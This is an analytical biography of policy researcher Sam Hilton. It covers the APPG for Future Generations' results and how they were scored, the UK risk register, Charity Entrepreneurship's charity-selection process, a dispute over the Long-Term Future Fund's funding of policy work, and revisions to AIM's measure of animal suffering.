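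By June 2022 the group had received over $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $60,000 from EA Funds, according to the EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*. In early 2024 Baylon had to stop work because of a family emergency, and the group had no steady income to pay someone to cover the work. With no secretariat, it lost its registration that March. Baylon started rebuilding it in mid-2025, and it was registered and holding events again in November.

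The inquiry into long-term policy making, which the group had started in 2019, was among the work that suffered. It had taken evidence from former heads of the civil service, former ministers and a Nobel laureate. In early 2022 Hilton hoped to publish the report within a month or two, but in December 2025 it was still a draft and out of date. Baylon planned to rewrite it.

### Scoring the results

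Hilton's method gives each policy change three scores. The first is a rating of low, medium or high for how far the change advances the organisation's long-term goals, and it doesn't measure whether those goals are good. The second, attribution, is the organisation's share of all the useful work that outsiders did to bring the change about. The third, the counterfactual, is the probability that the change would not have happened without the organisation.

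Attribution shares add up to 100%, but counterfactual scores can add up to much more. If ten organisations each take one step towards a new law, and the law needs all ten steps, each can truthfully claim a counterfactual score of 100%. The scores then total 1,000%, although each organisation may have done only a tenth of the work. A counterfactual score measures what would be lost if one organisation disappeared, so a donor who adds up all ten scores counts the same law ten times.

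In December 2025 Hilton revised most of his earlier scores. This time he scored the Lords committee and the risk review together, whereas the 2021 figures covered only the review.

| | 2021 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk review and Lords committee: impact | High | Medium |
| Attribution | 85% | 50% |
| Counterfactual | 67% | 67% |
| Scottish commissioner: impact | Medium | Low |
| Attribution | 95% | 45% |
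| Counterfactual | 95% | 95% |

He lowered the impact scores because less had changed than he had hoped, and the attribution scores because other organisations had done much of the work. Campaigners rarely downgrade their own scores in public, and his doing so makes the rest of his account easier to trust.

The Scottish counterfactual still looks too high. Hilton left it at 95% even though he acknowledged that others had kept up the pressure since 2021. By 2021 the SNP had renamed the promised law the "Wellbeing and Sustainable Development" Bill, and Brian and Hilton thought this was largely because other charities preferred that language. If those charities could get the bill renamed, they might well have secured something like it on their own. The original 95% for attribution also included Whitford's work, since she was a vice-chair of the group, so it doesn't separate out the secretariat's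 share, which a donor paying for the secretariat would want to know.

The 2021 report put the cost of a major policy success at about £35,000. This matches the two impact reports, which together cover three successes and £101,500 of spending, or about £34,000 per success. By the 2025 scores, the same spending produced one medium result and one low one, which is still cheap. Brian and Hilton had warned that later years might look more ordinary.

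Founders Pledge's outside evaluation, *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, recommended the group to donors for its "concrete preliminary impact" on policy. But it is a limited check on the group's own reports, because it lists much the same wins and doesn't estimate how much credit the group deserves or what would have happened without it. Founders Pledge also counted 32 parliamentarians, plus civil servants, at the launch of the risk paper. Brian and Hilton's breakdown has 32 people in total, made up of 23 parliamentarians and nine officials and staff, which suggests that the evaluation followed the group's reports closely.

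Giving What We Can then recommended the group based on that evaluation. It later dropped the recommendation, without judging the group itself, because it had stopped relying on evaluators whose methods it had not examined. Giving What We Can writes on its page that the group "created" the Lords committee, while Founders Pledge had credited the group only with supporting Lord Rees's request. Hilton's own review is more critical and more useful than either account.

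### What changed by late 2026

Hilton found that the government had noticeably improved how it identifies risks. The National Risk Register had become more detailed, and for some risks it had returned from a two-year outlook to the five-year one used in 2017. He also thought officials were relying less on the "reasonable worst-case scenario", a single bad but plausible version of each risk, which he considered misleading. He may have been too generous on that point, since the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report from July, says the register still sets out such a scenario for every risk.

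He saw less progress on accountability. The Cabinet Office had a new head of resilience, but the post had no legal powers, which leaves it well short of the Chief Risk Officer proposed in *Future Proof*. Ministers had promised in 2023 to invite outside experts to challenge the risk assessment, but he found no sign that they had done so. The Cabinet Office now reports that expert panels with independent chairs review each risk, so he may have been too harsh on this point. Spending rules had not changed. There had also been no big effort to prepare households for disasters, though in July 2026 the government announced a campaign for later that year.

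Hilton also complained that the register still left out very unlikely catastrophes such as supervolcanoes and AI disasters. The register does list AI, but only as a chronic risk. He suspected that officials were tracking the danger somewhere less public, and the government later confirmed this. In February 2026 someone in Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister replied that the science and technology department already covers them in a separate AI risk register, but he did not promise to include them in the public one.

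The new edition came out on 14 July 2026 with seven additional risks. Defence Online (2026) names five: three kinds of cyber attack (on data infrastructure, water and police systems), a large digital failure, and interference in elections and democracy. It describes AI as making cyber attacks worse, but none of the five is an AI disaster in its own right.

The Scottish government consulted on its promised bill in 2023 and then dropped it. Sarah Boyack, a Labour member of the Scottish Parliament, introduced her own version in March 2025, which would have created a Future Generations Commissioner. Hilton thought it unlikely to pass before the 2026 election. Two days after he posted his review, the committee examining the bill declined in its report to endorse it. On 22 January 2026 the Scottish Parliament rejected the bill's general principles by 91 votes to 25, so the bill fell, and Hilton's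 score of "low" now looks too high. NEN's *SNP vote down Boyack's Bill* pointed out that the SNP voted against the bill despite having promised such a law in its manifesto.

### What Hilton took from it

Hilton had learned that a government commitment does not by itself change policy, and that someone has to keep pushing afterwards. The Scottish case fits that lesson. He had feared that everything the group achieved would fade once he stopped, but its achievements on risk assessment lasted because others took over. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, for instance, responded to the 2023 register by asking the government to assess how vulnerable the country is to each emergency as well as how likely the emergency is. Allies in Scotland also kept up the pressure, but they lost.

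He also recommended that policy organisations review their results after five and ten years, and that funders insist on better reporting. He complained that many groups count meetings and newspaper mentions as impact. He remained unsure whether he should have stayed on unpaid when money was short, though he thought leaving had probably let him do more good elsewhere.

In 2021 he advised campaigning for policies that were likely to be adopted. This fits poorly with his own counterfactual score, because the easier a policy is to get adopted, the more likely it is that someone else was about to do it anyway. By 2022 he had improved his advice, suggesting that campaigners look for policies whose chance of happening they could raise from perhaps 10% to 70%.

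Hilton's views changed most on what to ask for. In 2019 he had argued for improving institutions in general, and the group pursued both that and better handling of extreme risks. In 2025 he wrote that he leaned more towards specific requests than he used to, and that work on particular dangers to future generations might have achieved more. The group's record partly supports this view. The bill, its most general project, took a lot of time and changed no law, while a narrow request for a committee succeeded within weeks of the pandemic reaching Britain. But the committee's subject, how government assesses every kind of risk, was still fairly general, and the group never won a change aimed at one particular danger that could be compared with it. Specific requests can also fail. The question about losing control of AI was very specific, and the minister referred the questioner to another department's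 list.

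## Research at Charity Entrepreneurship and the dispute over funding policy work, 2021 onwards

By the end of 2021 Hilton's main job was at Charity Entrepreneurship, where he ran the team that chose the ideas for new charities. He still worked one day a week for the APPG.

The programme worked like an incubator for start-up companies. Thousands of people applied. Those who got in spent eight weeks doing small tasks together, such as building a charity's website in a day, until they found a co-founder and an idea they both liked. They then sent a plan to a network of donors, who gave new charities up to about $200,000 each.

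Hilton argued for starting new charities even when good ones already need money. He told Hear This Idea that the Against Malaria Foundation would not exist if its founder had taken a senior job elsewhere. He also argued that effective small charities can be overlooked. The charity evaluator GiveWell reserves its top recommendations for charities that can absorb very large sums, so it can pass over a campaign that needs a few hundred thousand pounds a year, even if that campaign does more good per pound.

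### From hundreds of ideas to a few

For each subject, such as mental health or animal welfare, Hilton's team read around, brainstormed and asked outsiders for suggestions until it had 200 to 250 decent ideas. Team members then spent five or ten minutes on each idea, scored it independently and compared scores to narrow the list to about 50. They researched each of these for around two hours, then spent longer on fewer ideas, and finished with long reports on the best five to ten. The reports helped the team decide and later served as guides for the founders.

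In the quick round, the team asked whether a small new charity could carry out each idea, how good the evidence was, and whether anyone was already doing it. They also considered how much good it might do, how far it could grow, and whether it might cause suffering as well as prevent it. Some good ideas failed for lack of a suitable founder. For example, better coordination among animal charities looked useful, but only someone those charities already trusted could provide it.

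Charity Entrepreneurship's *Report & Audited Financial Statements 31 March 2024* (2024) and *Report & Audited Financial Statements 31 March 2025* (2025) give the numbers for five later rounds.

| Research round | Finished | Ideas listed | Top ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | July 2023 | 275 | 3 |
| Mass media | July 2023 | 160 | 2 |
| Sustainable development goals | February 2024 | 180 | 3 |
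| Farmed animal welfare | July 2024 | about 130 | 3 |
| Global health and development | July 2024 | about 240 | 4 |

The team kept about one idea in 66. Hilton was sure that it had rejected some very good ideas in the first cut, but he could not tell which. Among the 50 ideas that got further research, the quick scores only partly matched the final results, and a few of the ideas eventually chosen had first ranked near the bottom. If ideas ranked 45th were sometimes chosen, ideas ranked 55th probably would have been too if the team had researched them. The team could have checked this by researching a few rejected ideas at random in each round, which would have taken a few days.

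### Choosing a policy to campaign for

Many of the ideas were campaigns for new laws. The recommendations for 2022 included tobacco tax and road safety, the latter because seat belt and speed limit laws prevent injuries and many poorer countries lack them. The effects of such laws are fairly well known, but it is hard to predict whether a campaign will get them passed.

Hilton's 10%-to-70% test compares the chance that a policy will pass with a campaign and without one:

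Expected benefit = (chance with campaign − chance without) × value of the policy

Raising a policy's chance of success from 10% to 70% adds 60 percentage points. Raising a popular policy's chance from 80% to 95% adds 15 points, so that policy would have to be four times as valuable to be worth the same effort. A long shot that goes from 1% to 4% would have to be 20 times as valuable. The test therefore steers campaigners away from both easy wins and hopeless causes.

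It also predicts how much credit a campaign can claim. If a policy had a 10% chance without the campaign and 70% with it, one success in seven would have happened anyway, so the counterfactual score for a success is about 86%.

The 10% estimate of the chance that the policy would happen without a campaign may be too low. Hilton and Brian initially put that chance at under 10% for the risk review, but in hindsight raised it to about a third. If a campaigner makes the same mistake, the gain is 37 percentage points rather than 60, which reduces the expected benefit by nearly 40%. Campaigners would struggle to notice the mistake because they can't easily tell a policy that officials are already planning in private from one that nobody has thought of.

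Hilton's own report for the 2022 round was on improving the quality of foreign aid. A presenter of the podcast Hear This Idea pointed out that think tanks such as the Center for Global Development already worked on that. Hilton replied that it depended on the country. He said the Center was strong in Britain and America but did not try to build public support, and he saw gaps in Germany and in India, which now gives aid itself. This is a good answer, because the chance of success without a new campaign differs between countries.

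### Health security

In early 2022 his team was applying the same method to health security, which covers pandemics and other biological threats. This was the closest the incubator came to the extreme risks he had worked on in Parliament. When he described the work, the team's list was approaching 200 ideas. In October 2022 Charity Entrepreneurship announced two recommendations from this work, both for campaigns. One would seek better ways of paying for new antibiotics, which companies have little incentive to develop because doctors should use them sparingly. The other would seek guidelines to restrict "dual-use" research, which could help people make a biological weapon as well as a medicine. An account of how the team had ranked the ideas followed in June 2023, and the Forum lists it among the posts by weeatquince.

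The antibiotics idea became a charity that summer, the Alliance for Reducing Microbial Resistance. The other three charities from the same group of founders worked on diarrhoea, family planning and chronic disease, not on dual-use research or pandemics.

There was a strong case for choosing drug-resistant infection, which already kills a great many people. But it is a steady and growing problem whose deaths researchers can count, while an engineered pandemic has no such record. Scoring ideas on the quality of the evidence tends to mark down the rarest and worst disasters, which was Hilton's own complaint about the National Risk Register. The need to find a founder also counts against ideas for preventing engineered pandemics, because few newcomers could persuade virologists to accept limits on their work. These biases don't make the ranking wrong for an incubator, but they do make it a poor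 guide to which biological risks matter most.

### How the charities did

Hilton told Hear This Idea in 2022 that about two fifths of the incubator's charities had done extremely well and might become the best in their fields. Another two fifths had made progress but stayed small or were hard to measure. The remaining fifth had closed within 24 months, often because the founders fell out or Covid had wrecked their plans. When the presenter said two fifths sounded high, Hilton credited the process and admitted he was biased. He also pointed out the figures left out people who took the course and never founded anything.

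Charity Entrepreneurship renamed itself Ambitious Impact (AIM) in February 2024. AIM's *Fund the next generation of the world's most effective charities* still puts the closure rate at around 20% within two years. Since 2019, AIM has launched more than 50 charities, which have raised about $68 million and, by AIM's count, reached 75 million people.

The figure of two fifths doing extremely well is harder to check. The nearest outside measure is GiveWell funding, which two of the charities had received when Hilton spoke. By March 2025 nine had received it, almost a fifth of those launched. The true share of successes could be higher, because GiveWell concentrates on global health and would not fund a good animal charity.

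The 75 million figure is less informative than it seems. Family Empowerment Media has reached about 35 million radio listeners in Nigeria with dramas about family planning, and AIM expects the Lead Exposure Elimination Project to protect 46.6 million children from lead paint. These two figures add up to more than 75 million, so the total can't be a simple sum of what each charity reports. Hearing a radio drama is also a much smaller benefit than avoiding lead poisoning.

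The lead charity is still the best evidence for Hilton's approach. Within a couple of months of starting, it had persuaded Malawi's government to plan the removal of lead from paint, which he said would protect 215,000 children. It now works with governments in more than 20 countries, and Founders Pledge estimates the cost at $1.66 per child. It was the kind of new, small project devoted to changing policy that many funders in effective altruism were wary of.

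### Causes that nobody was comparing

Before Hilton joined the incubator, his Forum post "The case of the missing cause prioritisation research" (2020) argued that effective altruists had done far too little to find out which causes matter most. In 2022 he told the podcast Hear This Idea that they might be missing causes such as extreme pain, the decline of democracy, the way science is organised and the prevention of war. He thought people stopped looking once they had found a cause they believed in and started working on it.

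Hilton overstated the case when he said that nobody seemed to be focused on finding new causes. Open Philanthropy had investigated dozens, and in 2021 it chose two new ones, air pollution in South Asia and foreign aid policy. But Open Philanthropy was deciding where to put its own money, while Hilton wanted a small team that would keep exploring and make the case for new causes to everyone else. His incubator, Charity Entrepreneurship, included "exploratory altruism" in its recommendations for 2022, and the idea became the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research that year.

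In December 2021, his "Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism" explored the idea that longtermists and people who prioritise those alive today would end up doing much the same things if both did their work well. His research on planning points in that direction, because a longtermist who can plan only about 30 years ahead has to aim for a world in good order by then, which most people would want for their own sake.

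Effective altruists had a standard objection to arguments of this kind. In 2016 Gregory Lewis, later one of Hilton's co-authors on *Future Proof*, had warned them about "suspicious convergence". He argued that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best way to help people now were also the best way to help people in a thousand years, and that anyone who concludes that it is may want to avoid choosing. The warning applies to Hilton, who had one job focused on helping people now and another focused on the long term. His thesis is most convincing for pandemic preparedness and general competence in government. It is weakest for bednets, which save lives cheaply but do little to prevent catastrophe, and for some technical work on AI, which may help nobody for years.

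He also wanted longtermists to have their own incubator. The existing one relied on trials and cost estimates to pick ideas, and on donors who would back beginners. Longtermist projects had far fewer trials and cost estimates to draw on, and by 2022 Hilton thought they lacked such donors too.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, makes grants for work on the long-run future. In August, weeatquince (2022) argued in *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* that the fund invited applications for policy work but hardly ever paid for it, especially if the project was new.

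Hilton disclosed an interest in the matter. The only grant for influencing policy that he could find in the fund's public reports was one he had received in 2019 for the APPG. Staff told him of at least one more that they had not written up. He knew of five other applicants, including three groups that wanted to start think tanks. All five had seemed competent to him, but the fund had rejected them. Some applicants had heard that their project carried serious risks that nobody could specify, or that an anonymous adviser had vetoed it. One worry was that a project might succeed and then be hard to shut down. When Hilton applied again, he faced an hour of questions about whether any policy work was worth doing.

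Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who had asked the questions, called this a strawman. He had wanted to know how Hilton would overcome obstacles that people in policy often report, and he put similar questions to AI safety researchers. He wrote that he was probably the most sceptical person at the fund, and that he did not think anyone had yet had a real policy success for the long-term future. He added that nearly all policy applicants asked the fund not to publish anything about their grants. This undermines Hilton's first piece of evidence, because a count of public reports would miss most such grants.

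Asya Bergal, who ran the fund, conceded much more. The fund regularly supported policy research, but she set a much higher bar for projects that deal with policymakers. It had made three grants to such projects in the past year, two of them to new ones. She confirmed that she preferred experienced applicants, was warier of new organisations because they tend to continue after they stop being useful, and sometimes rejected applicants on confidential advice. In 2019 Hilton had himself listed most of the dangers she saw in a bad project, such as making an issue partisan. She added that a bad project could also discourage people from starting a better one later.

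Hilton agreed with all of that but disagreed about how to manage the dangers. Funders trusted senior people they knew, but he thought senior people often came with political baggage, while junior people could work unnoticed. He thought funders should examine the plan more closely and perhaps pay for someone to handle communications. He also thought they overlooked the risk of doing nothing, such as missing the opportunity Covid had created.

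Hilton worried most about advisers vetoing proposals. If five advisers each object to 30% of proposals, for unrelated reasons, only 17% of proposals will get past all five. With two advisers, the figure is 49%. Habryka replied that the fund rarely asked more than one or two, which removes the worst of the problem. But he acknowledged that one negative opinion was usually enough to stop a policy grant, and that the fund might be asking more people about policy than about other subjects.

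Ian David Moss, who had dealt with several of the movement's funders, agreed with Hilton. He thought a small group would struggle to get a bad law passed because so many interests compete over any law, and that funders hardly ever considered who would influence the minister if their applicant did not. Bergal replied that the rejected projects she remembered, many of them about AI, would have done little good even if they had succeeded, because what they wanted to ask for was not very good.

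In September Hilton returned to the thread because he felt he and Bergal had talked past each other. None of the rejected projects he knew of was about AI, and he too doubted that British AI policy could do much yet to reduce the danger. He guessed that an AI catastrophe was about three times as likely as one from biology or an unknown source, but that policy work in Britain could reduce the other risks about six times as easily, which would make work on them twice as valuable. He wrote that if the fund thought AI was a thousand times more pressing, that would explain its decisions, and it should say so publicly. He also published a list of policy projects outside America that donors might support.

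The person in charge confirmed Hilton's main point, that policy projects faced a higher bar. Hilton had less evidence that the bar was too high. He thought well of the five rejected applicants he had seen. Bergal had seen many more and did not think well of them, and neither could show the other the applications. The lead paint campaign suggests that beginners can change policy safely. When a reader brought up the removal of lead from the air, Habryka agreed that it might be a great success for the long term, but noted that longtermists had not been behind it.

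One of the five had since found money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founders were giving heavily to longtermist causes. Hilton thought FTX might have partly solved the shortage, but the exchange went bankrupt that November.

### Leaving the incubator

Charity Entrepreneurship lists Hilton as a senior manager from 1 November 2021 to 22 November 2024. He may have started earlier. The charity took its present legal form only in September 2021 and lists its co-founder as appointed that December, so these start dates probably record when staff moved to the new body. Hilton had accepted an unnamed job in early 2021, which could have been this one. Morgan Fairless took over as research director in August 2024, three months before Hilton left.

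The APPG for Future Generations' *About the Secretariat* also lists him as co-director of the Centre for Policy Foresight, the think tank through which he and Baylon ran the group. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a different body. He worked with its founders on *Future Proof*, but his CSER and APPG profiles mention no job there, and in December 2025 weeatquince wrote of it as a separate organisation.

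In the first half of 2026 Hilton helped AIM revise its measure of animal suffering, as *Growth Research, a Methods Site, and SADs 2.0 (AIM Research Update)* (Fairless, Murar and Cox, 2026) acknowledged. The measure sorts pain into four levels, from annoying to excruciating, and can convert them into a single number. An hour of excruciating pain now counts as much as about 50 hours of "hurtful" pain, down from 1,000 in 2025. Vasco Grilo, a frequent commenter on the Forum, objected that this makes 20 minutes of something like torture no worse than 16 hours of hurtful pain, and that practically everyone would choose the 16 hours.

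Hilton disagreed. He cited a study of 37 women who had just given birth, about a third of whom would rather have two hours of pain at nine out of ten than 18 hours at one out of ten. This is weak support for his figure. For that third, the severe pain was less than nine times as bad as the mild pain. For the rest, it was at least about nine times as bad, which fits 50 and 1,000 equally well.

AIM now puts the results for each level of pain first and gives the single number only for information. Hilton accepted that a single number has limits, as he had when he criticised expected value calculations in 2020, but still wanted the estimates. A charity that works on overcrowding instead of slaughter has already decided that long, milder pain matters more than short, severe pain, and he thought it should make that judgement openly.

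In 2026 he also became acting director of animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation founded in 2018 that works on several causes. According to Rethink Priorities' *Animal Welfare*, the department studies farmed fish, shrimp, insects and wild animals, and helps animal charities and their funders agree on strategy. That autumn Hilton was hiring one person to lead a new strategy team and another to work on insects and other land invertebrates.
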